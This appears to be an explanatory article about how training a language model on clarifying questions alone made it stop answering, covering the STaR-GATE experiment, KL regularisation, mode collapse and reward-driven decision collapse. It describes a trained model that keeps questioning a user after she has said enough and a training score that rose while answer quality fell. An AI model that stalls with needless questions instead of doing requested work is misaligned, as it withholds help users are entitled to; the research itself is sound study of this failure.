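# How training a language model to ask questions can stop it answering, and how KL regularisation prevents it

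## Asking, answering and how a conversational model is trained

A conversational language model is a program that writes the next message in an exchange with a user. Users often leave out something the model needs, and the model can either guess the missing information and answer or ask a clarifying question. Researchers can train a model to ask better questions, but the trained model may keep asking after the user has said enough and never carry out the request. One remedy is KL regularisation, an extra term in the training objective that keeps some of the model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version.

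*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) shows how several differently trained models handle the same conversation. Another language model plays the user, Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She asks how to prepare for a job interview. The model asks her about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what draws her to the organisation. She replies that she has studied astrophysics for years, that the interview is at a research institute, and that she sometimes struggles to explain her thoughts in non-technical terms. The model then gives five suggestions, the first of which is to practise explaining complex concepts simply, to a friend or into a recorder.

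In another version, the model was fine-tuned on data that contained questions but no answers. Its opening question is about as good. Zara replies that she is an astrophysicist, that she would like to emphasise her research experience, and that her hobby of sailing shows she can adapt. The model then asks how she plans to "highlight your research experience and problem-solving skills during the interview", which projects she would like to discuss, and how she means to work sailing into the conversation. These are more or less the things Zara wanted to find out. The message is fluent and picks up every detail she gave. Zara had not said exactly which role she was applying for, so one more question about that would have been defensible, but the model did not ask it.

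### The policy and its two acts

The vocabulary for describing this failure comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a conversational model, the state is the conversation history, meaning everything both sides have written so far, together with any standing instructions. Software converts the history into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers that show who is speaking. The action is the model's whole next message. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) models multi-turn conversation this way, with a policy that assigns a probability to each possible message given the history.

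Messages also come in kinds. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, use the term "dialogue act" for the intent behind an utterance, and for their experiments they allow the model two acts, clarifying and answering. With those two acts the policy splits into a choice of act followed by a choice of words:

p(message | history) = p(act | history) × p(words | act, history)

This is the ordinary chain rule of probability. It holds exactly so long as every message counts as one act and only one. (A message that offers a draft answer and then asks for corrections needs a ruling one way or the other.)

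Some invented numbers show why the split is useful. Suppose the model answers Zara's reply with probability 0.95, and one answer in five opens with the advice about plain explanations. The probability that Zara sees that advice first is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Now suppose further training cuts the probability of answering to 0.01 but doesn't change how the model words its answers. The probability of her seeing the advice first falls to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, even though the model's answers are as good as before.

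In older dialogue systems, as Chen and colleagues describe them, a planning module decided whether to ask or answer, and a separate generation module wrote a message of the chosen kind. An engineer could in principle retrain how the system wrote questions without changing how it decided when to ask them. A language model does not separate the two, because one set of weights produces the questions, the answers and the choice between them. Its probability of asking is the sum of the probabilities of all the messages that are questions.

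The opening of a model's message usually doesn't show whether the model will ask or answer. In the *STaR-GATE* conversations, the good answer to Zara begins "Based on the information you've shared", while another message, in which the model writes out its reasoning before asking a question, begins "Based on the user's request". Researchers who want to know whether a model asked or answered therefore have to classify the finished message, as Chen and colleagues do with a second model.

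A model can be designed to make the choice explicitly. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model for mathematics problems whose first token indicates whether a short answer or a long chain of reasoning will follow. The paper writes the model's policy as the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the remaining text given the token. This is the same factorisation, but here the first factor can be inspected directly.

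### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The habit of answering questions comes from training. After pretraining alone, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

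Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the step that turns this into an assistant. Trainers collect example messages, each with the history that came before it, and adjust the weights so as to lower the loss

L_SFT = −E[ ln p(message | history) ]

where E stands for the average over the examples. An example message to which the model gives probability 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.69, and one to which it gives 0.01 contributes 4.6, so the strongest pressure comes from messages the model would hardly ever have written.

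Trainers also decide which parts of a conversation count towards the loss. They normally leave out the user's messages, because the model isn't meant to learn to imitate the user. Lambert says that trainers commonly count either only the model's last message or all of its messages. If the model asks a question and then answers, counting only the last message trains it just to answer, while counting all of them also trains it to ask.

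In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the messages and a reward scores them. The basic form of the loss, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set it beside that of SFT, is

L_RL = −E[ A × ln p(message | history) ]

Here the average is over messages sampled from the model itself, and A, the advantage, is the reward of a message relative to the others sampled for the same history. Messages that score higher than the others become more likely, while those that score lower get a negative A and become less likely. SFT does not directly make messages less likely in this way.

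Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of human preferences, is not well suited to teaching clarifying questions. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. But a clarifying question shapes what the user says next, and its value becomes clear only after the user has responded and the model has answered. Andukuri and colleagues cite earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues (2023), which found that RLHF was associated with fewer attempts at follow-up questions. Trainers who want the model to ask questions must score whole conversations and keep the model from prolonging them. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* mentions one way to discourage long conversations, a discount that shrinks the reward with every further step.

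Training is on-policy when the messages come from the model being trained. Lambert notes that in RL the term strictly requires messages from the model in its exact current state, while people who work on preference tuning also use it for messages from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. On-policy data and RL often go together, but they are separate choices. Andukuri and colleagues, for example, had each round's model generate conversations, kept the best, and trained the original model on them with plain SFT.

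### KL divergence

To say how far training has moved a policy, one needs a way of comparing two probability distributions. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes x,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Take the two acts as the outcomes. After Zara's reply, let the old policy answer with probability 0.9 and ask with probability 0.1, and let a newly trained policy do each with probability 0.5. With the old policy as P and the new one as Q:

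- answering contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.529
- asking contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.1 × (−1.609) = −0.161
- the sum is 0.368

The figure is in nats because the logarithms are natural. For acts that the old policy chooses, the new policy's probability is lower by a geometric mean factor of about 1.44 (e to the power 0.368). A single term can be negative, as the one for asking is here, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With the new policy as P, the result is 0.511 instead, and the choice of direction matters when answers start to disappear.

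The example compares acts and ignores wording. The divergence over whole messages equals the divergence over acts, 0.368, plus the divergence between the two policies' wordings of each act, weighted by how often P chooses that act. If training had not changed the wording of questions and answers, the total would be 0.368. There are too many possible messages to sum over, so in practice researchers sample messages from P and average the difference between the two log-probabilities, ln P − ln Q.

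### Mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting

People often call the loss of answers "mode collapse", a term from earlier work on generative adversarial networks. In these, one network turns random numbers into, say, images, while another is trained to tell them from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to these networks, uses the term for a generator that maps many different random inputs to the same output. For example, a generator meant to draw all ten digits might draw only a few. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common.

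Language model researchers mostly use the term for a loss of variety. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) it means that RL has concentrated a policy on a small set of high-reward responses at the expense of others just as valid. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family, and found that the same training method affected variety differently depending on the data used in earlier stages. SFT does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to the target whether they start with too much variety or too little. In the factorisation, a loss of variety means that p(words | act, history) narrows. A model with this fault still answers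 Zara, but it may give every other job applicant much the same answer.

In Zara's second conversation, p(act | history) has changed so that one act has displaced the other. The questions may still be varied, so a test that measures only the diversity of the output could miss the failure. The closest precedent for using "mode collapse" in this sense is the work of Fang and colleagues, whose two modes are long and short reasoning. They first trained their model with a common RL algorithm that divides the learning signal on the opening token by the length of the whole response. Long responses therefore did little to reinforce the token that introduces them, and short ones dominated. Within 120 steps, the number of responses with long reasoning had dropped below 10 of the 1,024 sampled at each step. The collapsed model used short reasoning for both hard and easy problems.

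A policy has collapsed onto questions when p(ask | history) stays close to 1 whatever the history contains. Putting nearly all the probability on one act is not a fault in itself, since after a full reply from the user the policy should put nearly all of it on answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-turn clarification, uses "over-clarify" for a single case of asking when an answer is already warranted. A model can make that mistake occasionally and still be useful.

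Catastrophic forgetting is the older and broader term for losing capabilities while training on something new, and Shenfeld and colleagues trace it to work on neural networks by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers usually detect it as a fall in scores on tasks the model could do before. Collapse onto questions fits the definition, with answering as the old skill and asking as the new one. The model may have lost the ability to compose a good answer, or it may have kept the ability and stopped using it. The term covers both cases, and Zara would see the same thing in either. Researchers could investigate which had happened by writing the first sentence of an answer for the model and letting it continue. If the continuation were sound advice, that would suggest the ability had survived.

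## The experiment in which a question-trained model stopped answering

Both of Zara's conversations come from an experiment at Stanford University, which Andukuri and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling. They wanted to make a small open model better at finding out what a user needs. Their method, STaR-GATE, is named after two earlier ones. In GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model interviews the user in ordinary language before attempting the task. In STaR (the self-taught reasoner), a model attempts many problems and then trains on its own reasoning wherever that led to a correct answer. STaR-GATE similarly has the model hold many interviews and train on the most useful ones. The researchers expected that a model trained only to ask might forget how to answer, so they also trained a version on questions alone to test this.

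### Three models and a hidden persona

Language models fill all three roles in the experiment. The Questioner, the model being trained, is mistral-7b-instruct, which has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It is given only the user's name and request. The Roleplayer, mixtral-8x7b-instruct, plays the user from a written persona. The Oracle, GPT-4, writes the gold response from the same persona and request, without seeing any conversation.

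Andukuri and colleagues chose mistral-7b-instruct in early 2024 because its weights were openly available and it was among the best models of its size. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026.

The requests are the first 550 human queries in a public dataset. They are everyday questions, such as which wine goes with steak, how to contact a congressman, or whether to lease a car. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas. Zara's includes many details that she never mentions in either conversation. She grew up in a small coastal town in Croatia, where her father taught her to sail, she lost her mother early, and she has begun exchanging letters with the anonymous sender of a message in a bottle. The researchers divided the requests and personas into two training groups, each with 250 requests and 50 personas, and a test group with 50 requests and 10 personas. Pairing every request with every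 persona in its group gives 12,500 + 12,500 + 500 = 25,500 combinations, each with its own gold response.

The Questioner is working towards the gold response, which in Zara's case is an imperfect answer. It advises her to go through the job description, brush up on her latest research and check her internet connection, since an interview with someone on a remote mountain will probably be virtual. It also suggests a calming routine beforehand, "just as sailing calms you", and compares unexpected interview questions to the enigmatic letters. Few questions about a job interview would reveal the letters, and mentioning them does not improve the advice.

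During the interview, the Questioner's prompt forbids it to answer and requires an open-ended question in every message. The prompt threatens a $2,000 charge for giving a final answer without asking another question. The Roleplayer's prompt limits each reply to under three sentences and tells it never to answer its own request. After the interview, the researchers switch to a different prompt, which asks the Questioner for its final response. The Questioner therefore never has to decide for itself whether to ask or answer, because the current prompt tells it which to do.

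### Scoring a conversation

A useful question is one whose reply helps the model towards the gold response. The objective puts this as

J(Q) = Σ E[ ln p_base(gold response | task, conversation) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of task and persona, and E is the average over conversations that the current Questioner, Q, holds with the Roleplayer. The probability p_base comes from the original mistral-7b-instruct, whose weights stay frozen throughout. This model reads the task and the finished conversation, and the score is the log probability it gives to the Oracle's text.

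The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so we can see roughly which words raise a conversation's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen model gives the word "sailing" in Zara's gold response a probability of 0.001 if she hasn't mentioned her hobbies, and 0.05 once she has mentioned her boat. That one word adds ln(0.05 / 0.001) = ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, to the score. A word like "interview" is likely whatever she says, so it adds almost nothing. Questions are rewarded through the information in her replies, so nobody needs to judge them directly.

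### One round of training

Each round uses one of the two training groups. The current Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer for each of the group's 12,500 pairs, or 125,000 in total. Each conversation has one, two or three turns, where a turn is a question and its reply. The researchers set the stopping points so that the three lengths are about equally common, which keeps the model from overfitting to conversations of one length.

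The frozen model then scores the ten conversations for each pair, and the researchers keep the best one. They fine-tune on the 12,500 winners, leaving the user's turns out of the loss. For the version trained on questions alone, the loss on a conversation of K turns is

L = −Σ ln p(question k | task, earlier questions and replies), summed over k = 1 to K

Every term is a question. The last thing in the conversation is a reply from the user, and the loss has no term for what the model should write next. (The full method adds an answer at that point.)

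Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds, fine-tuning the original model each time. They used the newly trained model only to generate the conversations for the next round. That round used the other training group, so that a Questioner never interviewed people or took requests it had just trained on.

### What happened to the answers

The researchers used the test group to see whether better questions led to better answers. The trained model and the original model each held a conversation and wrote a response. GPT-4 read the persona, the request and the two responses in random order, compared the responses in up to 100 words, and picked one. If training had made no difference, the trained model would win half the time. Each win rate comes from 293 to 300 comparisons, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of just under three percentage points.

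The full method reached a win rate of 72% after two rounds, while the win rate of the model trained on questions alone fell over the rounds. Andukuri and colleagues show the fall in a graph but don't give a figure in the text. They say it happens because the model "forgets how to respond".

Zara's transcript is their example. Its final message, which asks two further questions about her research and her sailing, is the one the researchers labelled as the response for the win-rate comparison. They had already finished the interview and switched to the prompt for a final response, so the model was asking questions when its instructions called for an answer. The original model, in its own conversation with Zara, gave her ten suggestions, including reviewing current research in astrophysics, dressing professionally and bringing copies of her résumé. Much of this advice would suit any applicant,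 but she could act on it.

Each round starts again from the original weights, so damage cannot accumulate in the weights from one round to the next. Only the conversations differ between rounds. They cover different requests and personas, and a different model wrote their questions. These differences presumably made the later models worse.

The paper gives one transcript from this version but no count of questions among the roughly 300 responses at each round, so it is hard to tell how often the model asked when it should have answered. Collapse onto questions is a good explanation of the falling win rate, and the transcript supports it, but the win rate could also have fallen because the model still answered, only badly.

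The win rate could also understate the harm done when the model stopped answering. The judge was asked which response was "more aligned with the user's background and preferences", and wasn't asked whether either response did what the user requested. The two questions to Zara mention her astrophysics, the Andes and her sailing, so a judge who took the instructions literally might prefer them to ten generic tips.

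### Why the training score kept rising

While the questions-only model's win rate fell, its gold log probability rose each round, though it stayed slightly below the full method's. Anyone tracking only this measure would have concluded that the model was improving.

The trained model writes the questions, and the frozen original computes the probability of the gold response. J does not include the trained model's own probability of giving an answer, p(answer | history). If two Questioners ask exactly the same questions, but one answers 95% of the time when prompted and the other 1%, the frozen model gives them the same score because their conversations are the same.

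Zara's failed conversation would probably score rather well. Her reply mentions her astrophysics, the Andes and her sailing, and her gold response draws on all three, so the frozen model has the information it needs to give that response a higher probability. The score is calculated before the trained model writes its unhelpful message, so that message doesn't affect it.

The measure did show whether the questions brought out facts about the particular user. In the main version of the experiment, Andukuri and colleagues also scored conversations in which the Roleplayer had answered from the wrong persona. Those scores rose too, since two people's lives overlap (June, who runs a bistro, and Reece, who writes crime novels, both like to cook), but they were much lower than those for the right persona. Each point on these curves averages 5,000 conversations and has a very small error bar, but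 averaging more conversations would not have revealed a loss of answers.

Another gap between the two measures would remain even if the model always answered. The researchers took conversations from the fully trained model and had the original, frozen model write the responses. The win rate rose only to 57% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after the third, even though the same frozen model had been assigning ever higher probabilities to the gold responses. The researchers attributed this to the frozen model never having been trained to use a conversation to write a response.

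Part of the explanation may also be that scoring a text is different from writing one. If a better conversation raises the log probability of a gold response from −250 to −230 nats (again, invented figures), the response becomes e^20, or nearly half a billion, times more probable. But its probability is still only e^−230, so the model would practically never write it. The model's own output depends on which tokens are most probable at each step, and many of those may not have changed.

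*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) found a similar divergence in models trained on answers as well as questions. Its method builds on STaR-GATE by also training the model away from its worst conversations and responses. After the second round, gold log probability kept improving for a time, but response quality no longer kept pace. Dou and Liu also sorted 300 test cases by whether the questions and the final response were good or bad. Good questions usually led to a good response, but under STaR-GATE some led to a bad one. A gap between gold log probability and win rate is therefore not enough to diagnose collapse onto questions without also reading what the model wrote.

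### Reruns and newer models

Dou and Liu also came closest to replicating the experiment. They reran the full STaR-GATE method on Mistral-7B and got a win rate of 73.8%, close to the original 72%. On Gemma-7B, another small model from early 2024, they got 77.8%. GPT-4 judged every pair of responses in both orders, and the order strongly affected the results. With Mistral-7B, the trained model won 82.0% of comparisons when its response came first and 65.7% when it came second. The original experiment randomised the order, which should remove most of this bias from the average.

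They did not rerun the version trained on questions alone. Andukuri and colleagues also left it out when they tried one round of their method on llama3-8b-instruct. Nobody appears to have repeated the question-only training on a newer model, although the code is public and the STaR-GATE team has released weights from the main experiment. The finding that training on questions alone stops a model answering in this setting still rests on one 7B model.

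Three studies from 2026 trained other models to ask questions and found little or no loss of answering. In each of them, though, the models also produced answers or solutions during training. The nearest in design is by Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, who taught models that read images as well as text to ask searching questions about a picture. One version of each model trained only on a format in which the input is an image and the output is a question followed by its answer. Another version trained on a mixture of this and ordinary question answering. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on tests of answering questions about images:

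| Model | Before training | Question format only | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.3 | 70.1 | 71.1 |

Models trained only in the question format scored one to two points below those trained on the mixture, and only the newest model fell noticeably below its starting score, so none of them came close to collapsing. But these models wrote an answer after every question they trained on, whereas the questions-only Questioner never did. Their questions were also more like quiz questions than requests for missing information.

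*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) studies clarifying questions more like those in STaR-GATE. Su and Healey fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on conversations about company finances that contain both clarifying questions and answers. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Afterwards, they asked in 68% and 71% of such cases. The share of requests needing no clarification that they correctly chose to answer fell by only one and two percentage points.

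Su and Healey measured separately whether the model chose the right act and whether its final answer was correct, while the STaR-GATE win rate combines the two. On ambiguous requests, even when the models had rightly asked a question, Llama's final answers were correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%. Some of those failures began with a question about the wrong thing. Similar measurements of the questions-only Questioner could show whether it had stopped answering or was answering badly.

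In one case, learning to ask improved answering. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a Qwen3.5-4B model to write mathematics problems of a chosen difficulty. The model earned a reward when exactly one of two other models could solve its problem. It earned nothing for solving problems itself, but it still got better at answering competition questions, including those from the American exam AIME. A problem that only one of the two solvers can solve is hard to write without some idea of how to solve it, and the model was prompted to draft candidate problems with their solutions before submitting one. Writing these problems therefore gave the model practice in answering, which asking Zara which job she is applying for does not.

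## Why training on questions removes answers

The original model could already give Zara advice, so the questions-only Questioner's lack of practice in answering does not by itself explain its failure. Training on conversations without answers either damaged the model's ability to answer or stopped the model using it. Andukuri and colleagues did not investigate how this happened, so the explanation has to come from the mathematics of the training and from experiments on other models.

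### A score with no term for the answer

The training score ignores whether the trained model would go on to answer, so its derivative with respect to the probability of answering is zero, and it pushes that probability neither up nor down. This explains why nothing in the selection of conversations protected the answers, but not why they disappeared. The full method selects conversations with the same score but adds an answer to the end of each one, and its responses improved. Only the version without answers in its training examples got worse. The researchers measured this difference, so the missing answers are the best-supported cause. How their absence does the damage has to be inferred.

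### Every target is a question

The probabilities of all possible messages in a given context sum to one, so if fine-tuning makes questions more likely in the middle of an interview, it makes answers less likely there. This is harmless because nobody wants an answer at that point. The problem was that the model also failed to answer after the interview, where the training data had no examples of asking or answering. Training can change the model's behaviour there because the same weights compute the probabilities in both contexts.

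In a toy model with invented numbers, the log-odds of asking a question, ln(p / (1 − p)), are the sum of a term shared by all contexts and a term specific to each context. Before training, the language model asks with probability 0.50 in the middle of a conversation and 0.10 at the end. Training uses only examples from the middle and raises the probability there to 0.99, increasing the log-odds by 4.60.

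| | Middle of the conversation | End of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of asking before | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds before | 0 | −2.20 |
| Change in the shared term | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Change in the context term | +2.30 | 0 |
| Log-odds after | 4.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability of answering after | 0.01 | 0.475 |

At the end of the conversation, the probability of answering falls from 0.90 to just under a half, although the model was never trained directly on that context. The two terms change by the same amount because the loss has the same derivative with respect to each, and gradient descent uses a single learning rate for both.

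The shared term takes a larger part of the change when the training data cover more contexts. Interviews in the experiment had up to three questions. Suppose each of the three positions has its own context term and all start at 0.50. The shared term then receives the gradient from all three positions and moves three times as far as any one context term, so it accounts for 3.45 of the 4.60. The probability of answering at the end falls to 0.22. Varied training contexts usually help a model to generalise, but here they spread the habit of asking to the point where the model should answer.

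The toy model can also produce a small drop in answering. The Questioner's prompt already forbade it to answer during interviews. If the fine-tuning examples carried the same prompt, the model may have been asking 95% of the time before training began. Raising that to 99% shifts the log-odds by only 1.65, and with an equal split the probability of answering at the end falls to 0.80. The example therefore shows that training can change behaviour in an untrained context, but not how much it did so in the real model.

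A neural network has no single number for the shared term, but Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on invented biographies. They split the possible hometowns, employers and other answers into two halves, using one half for the people in set A and the other for the people in set B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed well before it had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then declined slowly.

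During the collapse, the internal representations of the old facts moved in the same direction. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the model's output scores across the facts in A, the collapse disappeared entirely and only the slow decline remained. When the new answers came from both halves, this shared shift largely cancelled out and the model forgot gradually instead.

Questions-only training resembles the version in which all the new answers come from one half, because every target is a question. This is only an analogy, since Palit and colleagues studied facts, not the choice between asking and answering. Their results also give a reason to doubt that longer training would help. In the pretrained language model OLMo 2 1B, old facts came back during training only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the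 manufacturer, the common shift kept helping the model predict them, and the old facts stayed hidden. A shift towards the wording of questions might similarly keep helping the model predict every question in the training data.

Using different prompts for interviewing and answering may not keep the two behaviours separate. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a prompt separates two modes in Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering unless the input includes an empty reasoning section. After RL on mathematics problems in the mode without reasoning, the largest model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. In 94% of comparisons, a response from after training was more typical of the reasoning mode than one from before, judged by the original model's probabilities.

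Behaviour from one mode had appeared under the other mode's prompt, so the prompt only weakly separated the two modes. The Questioner's case is only partly similar, because Zhu and colleagues trained and tested in the same mode, while the Questioner was trained on interviews and failed under a different prompt.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) argue in *When to Ask, When to Answer* that if one model both decides whether to ask or answer and writes the text, correcting a wrong decision also changes the weights it uses to write the question or the response. Their system freezes the model that writes and trains a separate component to make the decision.

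### Conversations that never reach an answer

A model that chooses whether to ask or answer can also stop answering because it gets too little training on answers. On-policy training uses only the messages the model samples, and a model that keeps asking rarely samples an answer.

Suppose the trainer samples eight messages for each conversation history and scores each one relative to the other seven. If the model answers with probability 0.9, nearly every group contains at least one answer, but if it answers with probability 0.01, 92% of groups contain only questions (0.99 to the power 8). When all the questions in such a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. When the rewards differ, the update favours the better questions. Either way, the update cannot reflect that an answer would have earned more, because the group has no answer to compare with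 the questions.

This loop is an inference, and it cannot explain the Stanford result, where the researchers had left answers out of the data.

The closest measurement is in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its models had to gather information through interaction before they could solve a task, and the reward depended on the outcome. The paper distinguishes between choosing actions that bring in information and using that information to update the model's view of the task. A model that used evidence badly gained little from a good question, so training gave the question little credit, while a model that asked badly had little evidence to practise on. Both abilities then stopped improving. These models gathered too little information, whereas the Questioner kept asking for more, but in both cases one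 half of the conversation prevented the other from being trained.

Training over many turns does not have to displace anything, however. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B model with RL in one simulated environment after another. After learning an online shopping task, the model learned a crafting game. Its shopping score slipped only from 86.50 to 86.32. The environments reward a model for completing its task, so the model practised finishing as well as searching throughout. The result fits the view that the damage comes from leaving answers out of the training, and not from the number of turns. (RL may also forget less than SFT for other reasons.)

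Two other results in the same study are less reassuring. After a 7B model was trained only in BabyAI, a grid world, its score at shopping fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list of permitted actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. Another model, trained on household tasks and then tested on questions that required a search engine, repeated nearly identical searches, got the same results each time and failed. This resembles what the Questioner did to Zara, though it is a single example.

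### When the reward favours one act

Reinforcement learning can also produce a collapse when the model samples plenty of answers. Take one context and let p be the probability of asking. If asking leads to an average reward r_ask and answering to r_ans, the expected reward is

J(p) = p × r_ask + (1 − p) × r_ans

This is a straight line in p with slope Δ = r_ask − r_ans. It is highest at p = 1 if Δ is positive, however small, and at p = 0 if Δ is negative. A mix of asking and answering is optimal only if Δ is exactly zero, in which case every value of p is equally good.

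Always choosing the same act in a given situation is usually right. In the task that Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed, the model must work out which object a shopper means. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two objects still possible, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the object and then answering correctly scores 0.9. With one object left, answering immediately scores 1 and asking first scores 0.9. The best policy therefore always asks when two objects are possible and always answers when only one is left.

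Training can stop a model answering when the reward doesn't favour answering at the point where an answer is due. If the reward doesn't penalise questions, then when one object is left, asking again and answering straight away are both worth a reward of 1, and any slight bias in the scoring decides between them. A discount for long conversations, such as the one in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, makes answering worth more.

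A model that can't tell contexts apart can also learn the wrong behaviour in some of them, even if the slope is right in every one. If asking is 1 point better than answering in 60% of cases and 1 point worse in the other 40%, the average slope is 0.2, so a model that treats all cases alike does best by asking every time.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a policy moves towards such an optimum. For two outcomes i and j, under idealised training with very small steps, they derive

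d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. With only the two acts, the advantage of asking is (1 − p) × Δ and that of answering is −p × Δ. Substituting these gives

d/dt ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p) × Δ

The right-hand side always has the same sign as Δ, so the policy never reverses direction under this objective. With Δ = 0.1, the probability of asking rises from 0.50 to 0.99 in about 540 units of training time. With Δ = 0.01, the same rise takes ten times as long. A reward that favours questions very slightly could therefore look harmless in a short training run.

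Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claims that the collapse is exponential and that it happens even when the rewards are equal. Neither holds for a choice between two acts. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change in the policy. If they are unequal, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, and the odds of asking eventually grow linearly with time, not exponentially. The equal-reward claim is more plausible when several good outcomes compete alongside bad ones, because the most common good outcome then gets the largest boost. In one of their experiments, a policy moved through a grid with four equally rewarded regions. They trained it with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each sample against others for the same prompt, and added a bonus for exploration, but the policy still concentrated on one region.

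One proposal is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. That suits tasks such as generating a range of candidate molecules, but it works poorly for deciding when to answer. If an answer earned a reward of 0.9 and another question earned 0.6, the model would ask again 40% of the time, even after the user had said enough. A KL penalty instead pulls the optimum towards the probabilities of an earlier model.

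### Decisions that become constant

The clearest measurement of a decision collapsing concerns the choice between reasoning at length and answering directly. In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) first used SFT to teach a large model to make this choice. They then applied RL to mathematics problems, where lengthy reasoning is nearly always worthwhile, and tested the model's choices on 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which needed reasoning.

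| Stage of training | Accuracy of the choice | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.795 | 0.616 | 0.959 |
| After RL on mathematics | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| After the same RL, with the choice left out of the loss | 0.813 | 0.670 | 0.938 |

Recall is how often the model reasoned when a prompt needed it, and precision is how often its reasoning was needed. Judging by the figures after ordinary RL, the model reasoned on all but about six of the 1,000 prompts. Lou and colleagues call this "decision boundary collapse".

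The last row comes close to isolating the cause of the collapse, which was the one-sided training signal on the choice of whether to reason. In this model, a single token just after the marker that opens the reasoning section determines whether any reasoning follows. The researchers left that token out of the loss and kept the rest of the mathematics training. The model could still learn to reason better, and its choice of whether to reason on everyday prompts stayed about as good as before. A model that asks or answers in ordinary prose usually has no such token, so the same fix would be hard to apply to the Questioner.

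Training only on examples that ask questions is like training on maths problems where reasoning is nearly always rewarded. In both cases, the same decision is always or nearly always correct during training, and the model carries it over to prompts where it is wrong. Lou and colleagues measured this effect with RL, for the decision of whether to reason rather than whether to ask a question, so their result supports the shared-weights account but does not prove it for questions.

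A reward that favours one kind of response does not necessarily cause a collapse. Fang and colleagues rewarded correct short responses more than correct long ones, but they attributed their model's loss of long reasoning to the division by response length. When they gave the opening token its own weight without changing the reward, long reasoning at first became more common because it was more accurate, then gradually declined as the short responses improved.

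Length probably matters because some problems have longer responses than others. Hard problems, on which long reasoning does better, also tend to have the longest responses, so dividing by length makes them count least towards a decision that the model makes the same way for every problem. If every long response had one length and every short response another, dividing by length would change the speed of the drift but not its direction.

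Models that can ask for clarification sometimes collapse into answering almost every query instead. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model with a reward for the final outcome, a reward for the information a question brings in, and a bonus that encourages asking when a query is ambiguous. With only the outcome reward, the model asked about just 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. Whether a model collapses into asking or answering depends on the reward and the training data, not on any special tendency of questions to take over.

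### Erased or no longer selected

All these causes affect whether the model asks or answers. None of them requires it to forget how to prepare for an interview, and the message to Zara suggests that it could still use her details correctly. The model may still be able to write a good answer but hardly ever start one.

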